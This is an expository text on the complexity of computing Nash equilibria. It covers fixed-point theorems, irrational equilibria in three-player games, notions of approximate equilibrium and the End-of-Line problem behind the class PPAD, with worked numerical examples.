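# Why exact Nash equilibrium is FIXP-hard and why approximation is the practical target for computing equilibria

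## Games, equilibria and the kinds of computational problem

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player of a game, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. It is the central solution concept of game theory, and economists use it to predict what rational players will do and to advise them. The mathematician John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, but his theorem does not show how to find it. The difficulty of finding one depends on the number of players and on whether an approximate equilibrium is enough. The two-player problem belongs to the complexity class PPAD, while the problem of finding an exact equilibrium with three or more players belongs to the class FIXP.

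Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, reports that he regularly meets researchers who could use better equilibrium solvers. He adds that a fast algorithm makes it somewhat more plausible that players could find an equilibrium themselves, while a proof of hardness counts against that idea.

### Games and best responses

A normal-form game consists of a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a table giving each player's payoff for every combination of actions. The players choose at the same time. Adding a constant to all of one player's payoffs, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change that player's preferences, so we can assume without loss of generality that payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

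Mehta's lecture slides, *NE Computation, PPAD and other TFNP classes*, use a penalty kick as an example. The table below gives the payoffs, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with the goalkeeper's first in each cell.

| | Kicker shoots left | Kicker shoots right |
|---|---|---|
| Goalkeeper dives left | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Goalkeeper dives right | 0, 1 | 2/3, 0 |

The goalkeeper wants to match the kicker and values a save on the left more highly, while the kicker wants a mismatch. No pair of definite actions is stable, because in every cell one player would rather have chosen the other action, so the players have to randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a profile gives one mixed strategy to each player. Each player draws an action independently, so the probability of a cell is the product of the probabilities of its actions. A player's expected payoff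 is the sum, over all cells, of each cell's probability times the player's payoff in it.

If the goalkeeper dives left with probability p and the kicker shoots left with probability q, the goalkeeper's expected payoff is pq + (2/3)(1 − p)(1 − q) and the kicker's is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff available against what the others are doing. The payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs of its actions, so putting any weight on a worse action lowers the average. A mixed strategy is therefore a best response only if every action it uses is also a best response. This condition gives two equations for the equilibrium. The goalkeeper will randomise only if both dives have the same expected payoff. Diving left gives q and diving right gives (2/3)(1 − q), so q = 2/5. The kicker will randomise only if both shots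 have the same expected payoff. Shooting left gives 1 − p and shooting right gives p, so p = 1/2. The expected payoffs are then 2/5 for the goalkeeper and 1/2 for the kicker, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The goalkeeper's payoffs determine the kicker's probabilities. Because the goalkeeper gains more from saves on the left, the kicker shoots there less often in equilibrium.

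A player's regret in a given profile is the most that the player could gain by deviating alone. Suppose that both players choose a side by tossing a fair coin. The goalkeeper earns 5/12 on average but would earn 1/2 by always diving left, so the goalkeeper's regret is 1/12. The kicker's regret is zero because both shots have the same expected payoff against a fair coin. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's regret is zero.

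Some games have several equilibria, and they need not be equally good. In another of Roughgarden's examples, two friends want to eat together, but Alice prefers the Italian restaurant and Bob the Thai one. Each gets 1 for a shared meal at their favourite, 1/2 for a shared meal at the other restaurant, and 0 for eating alone. Meeting at either restaurant is an equilibrium. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. They then eat alone with probability 5/9, and each has an expected payoff of 1/3, less than the 1/2 they would get from a shared meal at the other's favourite.

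### Two existence theorems

By Nash's theorem, every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many actions, has at least one Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies. Nash derived this from a theorem of Kakutani in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), then gave an improved proof based directly on Brouwer's older fixed-point theorem in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951).

Brouwer's theorem says that if C is a compact convex subset of d-dimensional space, every continuous function f from C to itself has a fixed point, meaning a point x in C with f(x) = x. Compact means closed and bounded, and convex means that the straight line between any two points of C stays inside C. All of these conditions are necessary. For example, a ring that turns about its centre has no fixed point, because the hole makes it non-convex. The function that adds 1 to every real number has no fixed point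 either, because its domain is unbounded.

The profiles of a finite game form such a set. In the penalty kick, they are the points (p, q) of the unit square. Nash defined a continuous map on the profiles that shifts each player's probability towards actions that would have given a higher payoff, and showed that its fixed points are exactly the equilibria.

Both theorems are existence results. Etessami and Yannakakis (2010) stress in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* that the proof of Brouwer's theorem establishes that a fixed point exists without showing how to compute one. On a line segment, repeated halving closes in on a fixed point quickly, but nobody knows a comparably fast method in two or more dimensions. After working through a simplified three-player poker game, Nash remarked that for much more complex games analysis "might only be feasible using approximate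 computational methods".

### The easy case: two players with opposed interests

In a two-player zero-sum game one player's gain is always the other's loss, so a single matrix A describes the whole game: A<sub>ij</sub> is what the row player receives, and the column player pays, when they choose row i and column j. Here the row player can ask a question that does not involve guessing what the opponent will do: which mixed strategy x guarantees the largest payoff v, whatever column the opponent picks? Written out, the task is to

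maximise v, subject to v ≤ Σ<sub>i</sub> A<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>i</sub> for every column j, with all x<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0 and Σ<sub>i</sub> x<sub>i</sub> = 1.

This is a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear expression under linear constraints. The column player solves a corresponding program to find the strategy that limits the row player's payoff to the smallest possible w. The two optima are equal by the duality theorem of linear programming. If both players use their optimal strategies, the row player cannot get more than w and the column player cannot hold the row player below v. Since v = w, neither can gain by deviating, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

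The penalty kick becomes zero-sum if the kicker loses exactly what the goalkeeper gains. The goalkeeper then maximises v subject to v ≤ p and v ≤ (2/3)(1 − p). The two bounds meet at p = 2/5, where v = 2/5, and the kicker's program returns the same value.

Many variants of the simplex algorithm, the best-known method for solving linear programs, take exponentially many steps on some inputs. But Yannakakis (2008), in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*, points out that other methods, such as the ellipsoid algorithm, solve every linear program in polynomial time. An equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game is therefore easy to compute.

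Two-player zero-sum games are easy to solve, but three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard as general two-player games. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who has only one action and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two. Finding equilibria of the new game is the same task as finding equilibria of the original.

### Measuring difficulty

Complexity theory relates an algorithm's running time to the size of its input in bits. For a game, the input is the payoff table, whose entries are fractions with numerator and denominator written in binary. If k players have n actions each, the table has n<sup>k</sup> cells with k payoffs in each, or k·n<sup>k</sup> numbers. With ten actions each, two players need 200 numbers, three need 3,000 and ten need a hundred billion. With many players, the table becomes impossible even to read. The most important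 hardness results concern games with two or three players, where the table is of modest size and so does not explain the hardness.

In binary, an error bound of ε = 2<sup>−100</sup> takes only about a hundred bits to write down, but an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to 1/ε would need about 2<sup>100</sup> steps to achieve it. Whether an algorithm counts as fast can therefore depend on whether ε is a fixed constant or part of the input in binary.

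An algorithm runs in polynomial time if some fixed power of the input size bounds its number of steps, up to a constant factor. Three classes of yes-or-no problems serve as landmarks:

- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.
- NP contains those for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT: given a logical formula in true/false variables, does some assignment of values make it true? The certificate is the assignment.
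- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE, since a machine can try all certificates in turn and reuse the same memory. No one has proved whether P equals NP, though most complexity theorists believe it does not.

Without outright proofs of hardness, researchers compare problems by reducing one to another. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for B would yield one for A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP.

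### Why NP-completeness is the wrong yardstick

SAT as just stated is a decision problem, because its answer is only yes or no. The answer to a search problem is the object itself, here a satisfying assignment. The difference is slight for SAT, because anyone who could decide satisfiability quickly could also quickly find an assignment for any satisfiable formula. They could set the first variable to true, check whether the formula is still satisfiable, switch the variable to false if it is not, and repeat this for each remaining variable.

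The decision problem "Does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is trivial because the answer is always yes. All of the difficulty is in finding an equilibrium, which is a search problem. Yannakakis defines a search problem by assigning each instance a set of acceptable answers, and the problem is total if that set is never empty. Factoring an integer is total, and so is finding an equilibrium, where any equilibrium is an acceptable answer.

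Asking whether a game has an equilibrium of a particular kind makes the problem a yes-or-no question again. Goldberg (2011) notes in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* that deciding whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that guarantees a player a certain payoff is NP-complete. This result shows how hard it is to choose among equilibria, but not how hard it is to find just one.

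A reduction from one total search problem, A, to another, B, needs two procedures. The first, f, turns an instance of A into an instance of B, and the second, g, turns any solution of the B instance back into a solution of the original. Reducing SAT to the equilibrium problem in this way would prove the equilibrium problem NP-hard, but Megiddo and Papadimitriou (1991) showed in *On total functions, existence theorems and computational complexity* that such a reduction would have a very unlikely consequence.

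If such a reduction to two-player games existed, f would turn any formula into a game, and g would turn any equilibrium of that game into a satisfying assignment or, if there is none, the word "no". The game produced from an unsatisfiable formula would still have an equilibrium, because every two-player game with rational payoffs has one whose probabilities are rational numbers with short descriptions. That equilibrium would be a short certificate that the formula is unsatisfiable. Anyone could verify it by applying f to obtain the game, checking that neither player could gain by switching actions, and applying g to get "no". Since every unsatisfiable formula would have such a certificate, NP would equal coNP, the class of decision problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. According to Goldberg, complexity theorists regard that as almost as unlikely as P = NP.

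The argument requires both that a solution always exists and that it can be checked quickly. In the travelling salesman problem, a shortest tour always exists, but finding it is NP-hard. This does not contradict the argument, because nobody knows a fast way to confirm that a given tour is the shortest. The argument also does not cover exact equilibria of games with three or more players, since these may involve irrational numbers, which cannot be written as fractions. For such games, it does apply to approximate equilibria, which have short rational descriptions.

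The obvious replacement for NP is TFNP, the class of search problems whose solutions always exist and are quick to check, but it is probably too broad to have complete problems. That every input has a solution cannot be seen from the form of an algorithm. It has to be proved by a theorem, which is topological for equilibria and number-theoretic for factoring. In *The Complexity of the Parity Argument* (1994), Christos Papadimitriou got around this by sorting total search problems by the kind of argument that guarantees their solutions. One of the resulting classes was PPAD.

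## Irrational equilibria and three meanings of approximation

Megiddo and Papadimitriou's argument used the fact that two-player games have equilibria with short descriptions. Some three-player games have no such equilibrium, so a solver must return an approximation instead. The quality of an approximation is commonly measured in three ways, and a profile that is almost perfect by one measure can fail completely by another.

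### Why two-player games have rational equilibria

Let A<sub>ij</sub> be the row player's payoff, and B<sub>ij</sub> the column player's, when they choose row i and column j. If the column player uses the mixed strategy y, the expected payoff of row i is Σ<sub>j</sub> A<sub>ij</sub>y<sub>j</sub>. This expression is linear because each unknown probability is multiplied only by a number from the payoff table.

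The support of a strategy is the set of actions it plays with positive probability. Suppose we know the supports of some equilibrium but not the probabilities. To find the column player's strategy y, we need probabilities that are zero outside the column player's support, sum to 1, give every row in the row player's support the same expected payoff, and give no other row a higher one. The conditions on the row player's strategy x are analogous, with B in place of A. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, write these conditions as a linear program and point out that every solution is a Nash equilibrium. The program has a solution because the original equilibrium satisfies it, and any linear program with rational coefficients that has a solution has a rational one.

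The solution is also short. A corner of the program's feasible region solves a system with as many equations as unknowns, so each probability is a ratio of two determinants built from the payoffs. The determinant of a k × k matrix of b-bit integers has at most about k(b + log<sub>2</sub> k) bits. For a game with ten actions per player and three-digit integer payoffs, the numerators and denominators have fewer than fifty digits.

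The penalty kick was a case of this: both supports contained both actions, and two linear equations gave the answer.

Finding the supports remains difficult. A game with m rows and n columns has fewer than 2<sup>m+n</sup> pairs of supports, and one could try a linear program for each. That is about a million programs when each player has ten actions, and more than 10<sup>30</sup> when each has fifty. The two-player problem is therefore essentially combinatorial, even though the strategies are continuous.

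### Three players and the square root of two

With a third player, the payoff of the first player's action i becomes Σ<sub>jk</sub> u(i,j,k)y<sub>j</sub>z<sub>k</sub>, where y and z are the strategies of the other two. Their probabilities multiply because they randomise independently. *A vector bundle approach to Nash equilibria* (2025) explains that deleting the unused actions turns any equilibrium into a fully mixed equilibrium of a smaller game, where every remaining action has positive probability. But the conditions for a fully mixed equilibrium are now polynomial equations, so knowing the supports helps less than it did with two players.

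Take a game in which each of three players picks A or B. B always pays 0. A pays 1, except that it pays −1 if both of the others also pick A. (A might be a small boat that carries two people and sinks under three.) If the other two pick A with probabilities q and r, both do so with probability qr, and A's expected advantage over B is

(1 − qr) − qr = 1 − 2qr.

Suppose all three players pick A with the same probability p. If p were 1, A's advantage would be −1 and everyone would prefer B. If p were 0, A's advantage would be 1 and everyone would prefer A. In equilibrium, p must therefore lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the players are indifferent and 1 − 2p² = 0. The only symmetric equilibrium has p = 1/√2 ≈ 0.7071, which is irrational. Nash also proved in 1951 that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects its symmetries. In this game, giving the three interchangeable players the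 same equilibrium advice therefore requires an irrational probability.

The game also has rational equilibria if the players may behave differently. In one kind, one player picks B and the others pick A. Switching would lower the B player's payoff from 0 to −1 and each A player's payoff from 1 to 0. In the other kind, one player always picks A and the other two toss fair coins. The advantage of A is 1 − 2 · 1 · ½ = 0 for each coin-tosser and 1 − 2 · ¼ = ½ for the third player. There are three equilibria of each kind, one for each choice of the odd player out, so the game has seven including the symmetric one. A solver that may return any equilibrium could avoid the square root in this game.

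### Games with no rational equilibrium

Other games have no rational equilibrium. One example is the simplified three-player poker game that Nash analysed in the same paper, which has only one equilibrium. Each player antes two chips and receives one card, high or low with equal chance. In the equilibrium, the first player opens the betting on a high card with probability α = (21 − √321)/10 ≈ 0.308, which is irrational. The other probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 are simple fractions in α, such as (5α + 1)/4 ≈ 0.635, so they are irrational too.

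*Nash Equilibria with Irradical Probabilities* (Orzech and Rinard, 2025) gives a smaller example. Each of the three players has two actions, 0 and 1, and every payoff is 0, 1 or 2. The table lists the players' payoffs in order.

| Actions of players 1 and 2 | Player 3 chooses 0 | Player 3 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
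| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |

Let x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>3</sub> be the probabilities that the players choose action 0. Orzech and Rinard first rule out, case by case, every equilibrium in which some player uses a single action. All three players must then be indifferent, which requires

x<sub>2</sub>(2 − x<sub>3</sub>) = 1, 1 − 2x<sub>3</sub> = x<sub>1</sub>(1 − x<sub>3</sub>), and 3x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> = 1.

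The first and third equations give x<sub>1</sub> = (2 − x<sub>3</sub>)/3. Substituting this into the second gives x<sub>3</sub>² + 3x<sub>3</sub> − 1 = 0, whose only root between 0 and 1 is (√13 − 3)/2 ≈ 0.303. The other two probabilities, about 0.566 and 0.589, also involve √13. The documentation for Gambit, a game-theory software package, contains another example, *Three-player game with a unique Nash solution in irrational strategies*, with payoffs from 0 to 3. Solving its indifference conditions the same way gives solutions that involve √601.

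The irrationality comes from the players' independence. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a cell of the payoff table at random and privately tells each player which action to take, and no player can gain by disobeying. The unknowns are the probabilities of the cells, and the conditions on them are linear for any number of players. The correlated equilibria therefore form a polytope, a flat-sided solid, and its corners are rational. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the cell probabilities are products of the players' own probabilities. *On the geometry of Nash equilibria and correlated equilibria* (Nau, Gomez Canovas and Hansen, 2004) proves that all Nash equilibria lie on the boundary of this polytope. The equilibrium of Nash's poker game is on the boundary but cannot be a corner, because it is irrational.

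With three players and two actions each, some equilibrium always needs nothing worse than square roots. Orzech and Rinard prove this, and then show that it stops being true with a fourth player. Their four-player game, again with two actions per player and payoffs of 0, 1 and 2, has a single equilibrium, in which the first player's probability is about 0.529. That number is a root of

7z<sup>6</sup> − 42z<sup>5</sup> + 89z<sup>4</sup> − 83z<sup>3</sup> + 40z<sup>2</sup> − 10z + 1,

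and no formula made of rational numbers, arithmetic and roots of any order expresses it. They construct such games for every larger number of players as well.

### Datta's universality theorem

Nash remarked that the equilibria of a game form pieces of algebraic varieties. A real algebraic variety is the set of real solutions of a system of polynomial equations, such as a circle, the surface of a doughnut or a few isolated points. Datta proved a kind of converse in *Universality of Nash Equilibria*. Every real algebraic variety has the same shape as the set of fully mixed equilibria of some three-player game. It also has the same shape as the set of fully mixed equilibria of some game with more players but only two actions for each.

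The construction is easiest to follow for a polynomial in one unknown, such as c<sub>3</sub>x³ + c<sub>2</sub>x² + c<sub>1</sub>x + c<sub>0</sub>. We can evaluate it from the inside out as ((c<sub>3</sub>x + c<sub>2</sub>)x + c<sub>1</sub>)x + c<sub>0</sub>, multiplying by x once at each step. The probability of the first player's first action represents x, and the probabilities of the second player's actions represent the successive brackets, rescaled to fit between 0 and 1. The third player's indifference conditions contain products of the other two players' probabilities, and suitable payoffs can give these conditions any coefficients. Each condition can therefore force one bracket to equal x times the previous bracket plus a constant, and the last condition sets the whole polynomial to zero.

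Datta encodes a polynomial of degree d in a three-player game that needs only two actions for the first player and about d/2 + 1 for each of the other two. The fully mixed equilibria correspond one to one to the polynomial's roots between 0 and 1, and each root is the first player's probability of playing one of the two actions. For example, a polynomial of degree ten fits into a game with 2, 6 and 6 actions.

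The general theorem is weaker than this in one respect. "The same shape" allows stretching and thickening by extra dimensions, so, as Orzech and Rinard caution, it preserves the topology of the solution set but not necessarily the numerical values of the solutions. The theorem shows that the equilibria of three-player games can be as complicated as the solutions of polynomial equations in general, but it does not prove that equilibria are hard to compute, for three reasons given by Etessami and Yannakakis. First, the game generally has other equilibria that are not fully mixed, and a solver could return one of those. Second, a system of polynomial equations may have no solution, whereas a game always has an equilibrium. Third, the number of actions in the construction grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

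### What a solver can return

An irrational number can still have an exact finite description. For example, (√13 − 3)/2 is the root of x² + 3x − 1 between 0 and 1. But such descriptions can be very large. In Orzech and Rinard's game, which has five players with two actions each, the polynomials have degree 26 and ten-digit coefficients. Etessami and Yannakakis build three-player games of modest size whose equilibrium probabilities are proportional to a sum of n square roots, and the polynomial for such a sum can have a degree of about 2<sup>n</sup>.

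The usual course is therefore to return fractions that are approximately right. There are three common definitions of "approximately right", all with payoffs between 0 and 1:

- An ε-equilibrium is a profile in which no player's regret exceeds ε.
- A well-supported ε-equilibrium is a profile in which every action that a player uses has an expected payoff within ε of that player's best response.
- A near-exact equilibrium, at distance ε, is a profile whose every probability differs by at most ε from the corresponding probability in one and the same exact equilibrium.

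The literature often calls the third kind a strong approximation and the first a weak one. The first two measure payoffs and can be checked using only the profile and the payoff table. The third measures probabilities, and checking it requires knowing where the exact equilibria are, which makes it by far the hardest of the three to guarantee.

The game of A and B shows how the measures differ. If every player picks A with probability 0.7, a rational number close to 1/√2, the expected payoff is 1 − 2(0.7)² = 0.02 from A and 0 from B. Each player therefore expects 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014. Always picking A would give 0.02, so the regret is 0.006. B, the worse of the two actions in use, falls short of the best response by 0.02. The nearest exact equilibrium is the symmetric one, at a distance of 1/√2 − 0.7 ≈ 0.0071.

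These payoffs range from −1 to 1. We rescale them to [0, 1] by adding 1 and dividing by 2, which halves the regret and the shortfall but doesn't change the probabilities.

| Measure | Payoffs from −1 to 1 | Payoffs from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Shortfall of the worse action | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Distance from an exact equilibrium | 0.0071 | 0.0071 |

So the profile is a 0.003-equilibrium, a well-supported 0.01-equilibrium and a near-exact equilibrium at distance 0.0071. The rescaling also shows why ε means little unless we know the range of the payoffs. Multiplying a player's payoffs by a thousand doesn't change the exact equilibria, but it multiplies that player's regret by a thousand.

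Even a very accurate near-exact equilibrium may not determine the supports of the exact one. If the approximation gives an action probability 0.0001, the action's exact probability may be small but positive, or it may be zero. The approximation may not determine the first binary digit of a probability either, because a probability very close to ½ can be on either side of it.

### Converting one kind into another

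A player's regret is the average shortfall of the actions in use, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, B has a shortfall of 0.02 and a probability of 0.3, so the regret is 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006. An average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, so every well-supported ε-equilibrium is also an ε-equilibrium.

The converse fails because a player can play a very bad action with small probability. A player who puts probability 0.01 on an action that earns 1 less than a best response, and otherwise plays a best response, has a regret of only 0.01. But the profile is well supported only for ε = 1, which guarantees nothing.

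The remedy is to delete the bad actions. For two-player games, Chen and colleagues show how to turn any ε²/8-equilibrium into a well-supported ε-equilibrium in polynomial time:

1. For each player, find the actions whose shortfall is at least ε/2. Their total probability must be below ε/4, since otherwise the player could gain at least (ε/2)(ε/4) = ε²/8 by moving that probability to a best response.
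2. Set the probabilities of these actions to zero and raise the player's other probabilities to make up the difference.
3. Each opponent's strategy has now changed by less than ε/4 in total probability, so the expected payoff of any action has moved by at most ε/4, and the gap between any two actions by at most ε/2. An action that survived had a shortfall below ε/2 before the change and therefore has one below ε after it.

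The loss is substantial for moderate ε. We must start from a regret of 0.00125 to obtain a well-supported 0.1-equilibrium this way. The loss matters much less for very small ε, because squaring only doubles the number of binary digits of accuracy and dividing by 8 adds three more. According to Etessami and Yannakakis, the two notions are equivalent up to polynomial-time conversion for any number of players if ε is given in binary as part of the input. The two notions have to be studied separately when ε is a fixed constant.

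A strategy profile close to an exact equilibrium also has low regret. Expected payoffs are sums of products of probabilities, so a small change in the probabilities changes the payoffs only slightly. Chen and colleagues bound the regret for two-player games with n actions each. If we cut off every probability in an exact equilibrium after P binary digits and rescale each player's probabilities to sum to 1, the regret is at most 3n · 2<sup>−P</sup>. With a hundred actions and twenty digits, that is below 0.0003.

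A profile close to an exact equilibrium is not necessarily well supported. In the earlier example, one player picks B and the other two pick A in equilibrium. If the first player instead picks A with probability 0.001, the new profile is at distance 0.001 from the exact equilibrium, and that player's regret is 0.0005 on the scale from 0 to 1. But A has a shortfall of ½ for that player. Removing A from the player's strategy restores the exact equilibrium.

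### How a tiny regret can go with a large distance

Low regret does not imply that an exact equilibrium is nearby. Suppose a player has two actions, and the first gives a payoff δ higher than the second whatever anyone else does. In the only exact equilibrium, the player always uses the first action. Always using the second is a δ-equilibrium, but its distance from the exact one is 1, the largest possible distance between two probabilities.

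Etessami and Yannakakis compare this to a physical system that is still far from its resting point even though the net force on it is very small.

The problem is easy to detect here because δ appears in the payoff table, so writing it down never takes more bits than the table itself. Requiring a regret below δ/2 would force the probability of the worse action below ½. Each further bit of accuracy would halve the distance again.

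Etessami (2008), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Fixed Points of Algebraic Functions*, discusses a general fact about fixed points which implies that, for any single game and any distance, every profile with sufficiently small regret lies within that distance of an exact equilibrium. Otherwise, there would be a sequence of profiles whose regrets shrink to zero but which all stay at least that distance from every equilibrium. Because the set of profiles is compact, some subsequence would converge, and its limit would have zero regret. The limit would then be an equilibrium, which contradicts the assumption that the sequence stays away from every equilibrium. This argument does not show how small the regret must be, and for games with three or more players the required regret can be extraordinarily small.

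Multiplication is again the cause. Suppose that two players, X and Y, each independently say "yes" with probability t. A third player, the bettor, chooses between two bets. The first pays 1 if X and Y both say yes, and the second pays 1 if a fourth player, the follower, says yes. The follower earns 1 for saying yes when the bettor takes the first bet, or for saying no when the bettor takes the second.

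In equilibrium the follower must say yes with probability exactly t². If that probability were lower, the bettor would always take the first bet, and the follower would then always say yes. If it were higher, the bettor would always take the second bet, and the follower would never say yes. Both cases are contradictions. A second bettor and follower with the same payoffs give us another independent player who says yes with probability t². We now have two such players, as we did at the start, so we can repeat the step.

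The probabilities start at 1/2, for a fair coin, and continue 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on, reaching 2<sup>−2<sup>m</sup></sup> after m rounds. Ten rounds give 2<sup>−1024</sup>, which is less than one in 10<sup>308</sup>, and after twenty rounds the exponent exceeds a million. Every payoff in the game is 0 or 1, so the payoff table gives no indication that the probabilities become this small.

This version adds four players in every round, so its payoff table would be enormous. Etessami and Yannakakis keep the number of players fixed at ten by giving each player a block of actions for every round. Some players only bet on which block an opponent will choose, which forces the opponent to give every block the same total probability. A transformation that Bubelis published in 1979 then turns the ten-player game into a three-player game, and the table's size remains polynomial in the number of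 rounds.

The last step uses the tiny probability to create a tiny difference in payoffs. Etessami and Yannakakis design the three-player game so that in its only equilibrium, the first player uses two particular actions with probabilities t/K and 2t/K, where t = 2<sup>−2<sup>m</sup></sup> and K is a scaling factor. They then add a fourth player, who has two options and earns 1 for correctly guessing which of the two actions the first player uses. Guessing the second action earns t/K more on average, so the fourth player always guesses it in the exact equilibrium. If the fourth player always guesses the first action instead and the other players keep their strategies, the regret is below t, but the distance from the only exact equilibrium is 1.

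To use only three players, they give the guessing to the third player, who guesses almost all the time and plays the original role with the small remaining probability. That probability is enough to keep the chain of squarings in place. The distance is then 1 − 2<sup>−poly(n)</sup>, where n measures the size of the game and poly(n) is a polynomial in n. By their Corollary 11, for every n there is a game of size proportional to n that has a single equilibrium and an ε-equilibrium at this distance from it, where ε is doubly exponentially small in a fixed power of n.

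Choosing a smaller ε is no longer a practical remedy, because just writing down the required ε would take a number of bits exponential in the size of the game. In slides from 2007, Etessami and Yannakakis conjectured that this is essentially the worst case, so that an ε much smaller than this would bring every ε-equilibrium close to an exact one.

### Why two-player games escape

In a two-player game, an ε with polynomially many bits is always enough. Etessami and Yannakakis prove this with linear programming. An action in an ε-equilibrium is called rare if its probability is at most √ε. Every other action must have a shortfall of at most √ε, because otherwise the player could gain more than ε by dropping it.

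We next look for a nearby profile where a single number z bounds both the probabilities of the rare actions and the shortfalls of the others. With two players, these conditions are linear, so finding the smallest possible z is a linear program. The ε-equilibrium satisfies the conditions with z = √ε. The smallest z is a fraction whose length is at most some polynomial q in the size of the game and the number of bits in the distance we want, so it is either zero or at least 2<sup>−q</sup>. If we chose ε so that √ε is below 2<sup>−q</sup>, the smallest z must be zero. At z = 0 the rare actions have probability zero and all the others are best responses, so the solution is an exact equilibrium close to the profile we started from.

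With three players, the conditions contain products of unknowns, and the smallest positive value that a short system of such conditions can produce may be as small as 2<sup>−2<sup>m</sup></sup>. The gap between zero and 2<sup>−q</sup> that the proof depends on then no longer exists. For two players, the proof also shows how to turn an ε-equilibrium with small enough ε into an exact equilibrium in polynomial time by solving one more linear program.

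## PPAD, the class of two-player and small-error equilibria

PPAD stands for "polynomial parity argument on directed graphs". The argument concerns graphs where each vertex has at most one incoming and one outgoing arrow. Such a graph consists of separate lines and cycles, and possibly some isolated vertices. Every line has two ends, so a graph with one known end must have another. Finding another end is easy if we can see the whole graph, but it becomes hard when the graph is exponentially large and we can only look at one vertex at a time.

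### The End-of-Line problem

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, define the basic problem of the class with two Boolean circuits, S for "successor" and P for "predecessor". Each takes a string of n bits and returns another. The vertices of the graph are the 2<sup>n</sup> strings, and an arrow runs from x to y whenever S(x) = y and P(y) = x. Because both circuits have to agree, no vertex can have two arrows in or two arrows out. The string of n zeros, 0<sup>n</sup>, is the known end: the circuits satisfy P(0<sup>n</sup>) = 0<sup>n</sup> ≠ S(0<sup>n</sup>), so no arrow leads into it. The task is to find a string x for which

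P(S(x)) ≠ x, or S(P(x)) ≠ x and x ≠ 0<sup>n</sup>.

The first condition means that no arrow leaves x, and the second means that no arrow enters it. Here is an instance with n = 3.

| x | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S(x) | 101 | 001 | 100 | 011 | 111 | 011 | 001 | 010 |
| P(x) | 000 | 110 | 111 | 101 | 010 | 000 | 110 | 100 |

The graph contains the line 000 → 101 → 011, the line 110 → 001 and the cycle 010 → 100 → 111 → 010. The valid answers are 011, 110 and 001, and any one is enough. Each line has two ends, so the number of ends other than the known one is always odd.

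PPAD is the class of total search problems that reduce to End-of-Line in polynomial time. A problem in the class is PPAD-complete if End-of-Line also reduces to it.

The obvious method, starting at 0<sup>n</sup> and applying S until the line ends, can take too long to be practical. A circuit with a few thousand gates can describe a graph with n = 100, which has about 10<sup>30</sup> vertices, and the line from 0<sup>n</sup> may run through a large share of them. At a billion steps per second, visiting every vertex would take about 40 trillion years. Checking every string in order is no faster in the worst case.

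### Sperner's lemma and approximate fixed points

To show that a problem belongs to PPAD, we have to find lines in it whose ends are solutions. For fixed points, Sperner's 1928 lemma supplies the lines. The lemma concerns a triangle whose corners have the colours 0, 1 and 2, and which is cut into small triangles. Each new vertex gets one of these colours, but a vertex on a side of the large triangle must have the colour of one of that side's two ends. However we cut and colour the triangle, some small triangle has corners of all three colours.

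The proof treats each small triangle as a room and each edge with one end coloured 0 and the other 1 as a door, then walks from room to room. A room with all three colours has exactly one door, a room with only the colours 0 and 1 has two, and every other room has none. Doors to the outside occur only on the side between corners 0 and 1, and their number is odd. Goldberg adds a strip of triangles along this side that leaves one outer door. Suppose we enter by that door and leave each room by its other door. We can't come back out, because there is no second outer door, and we can't return to an earlier room, because it would need a third door. The walk must therefore end in a three-coloured room. If we always cross doors with colour 0 on the left, each step has a direction, and we have an instance of End-of-Line.

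To apply the lemma to a Brouwer function f on the triangle, we write each point as three non-negative coordinates that sum to 1. We colour each point with a coordinate that is positive there and that f does not increase. Such a coordinate always exists, since f would otherwise increase every positive coordinate and the sum would exceed 1. This colouring obeys Sperner's rule on the sides. In a three-coloured triangle, each coordinate fails to increase at one of the corners. If that triangle is tiny and f does not change too abruptly, no coordinate can increase by much anywhere in it. None can decrease by much either, because the sum stays at 1, so f barely moves any point in it.

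The economist Herbert Scarf turned walks of this kind into an algorithm for approximate fixed points and market prices, as Chen and colleagues recount. The walk can be very long, because cutting each side into 2<sup>50</sup> parts produces 2<sup>100</sup> small triangles. But about a hundred bits can name any one of them, so the End-of-Line circuits stay small.

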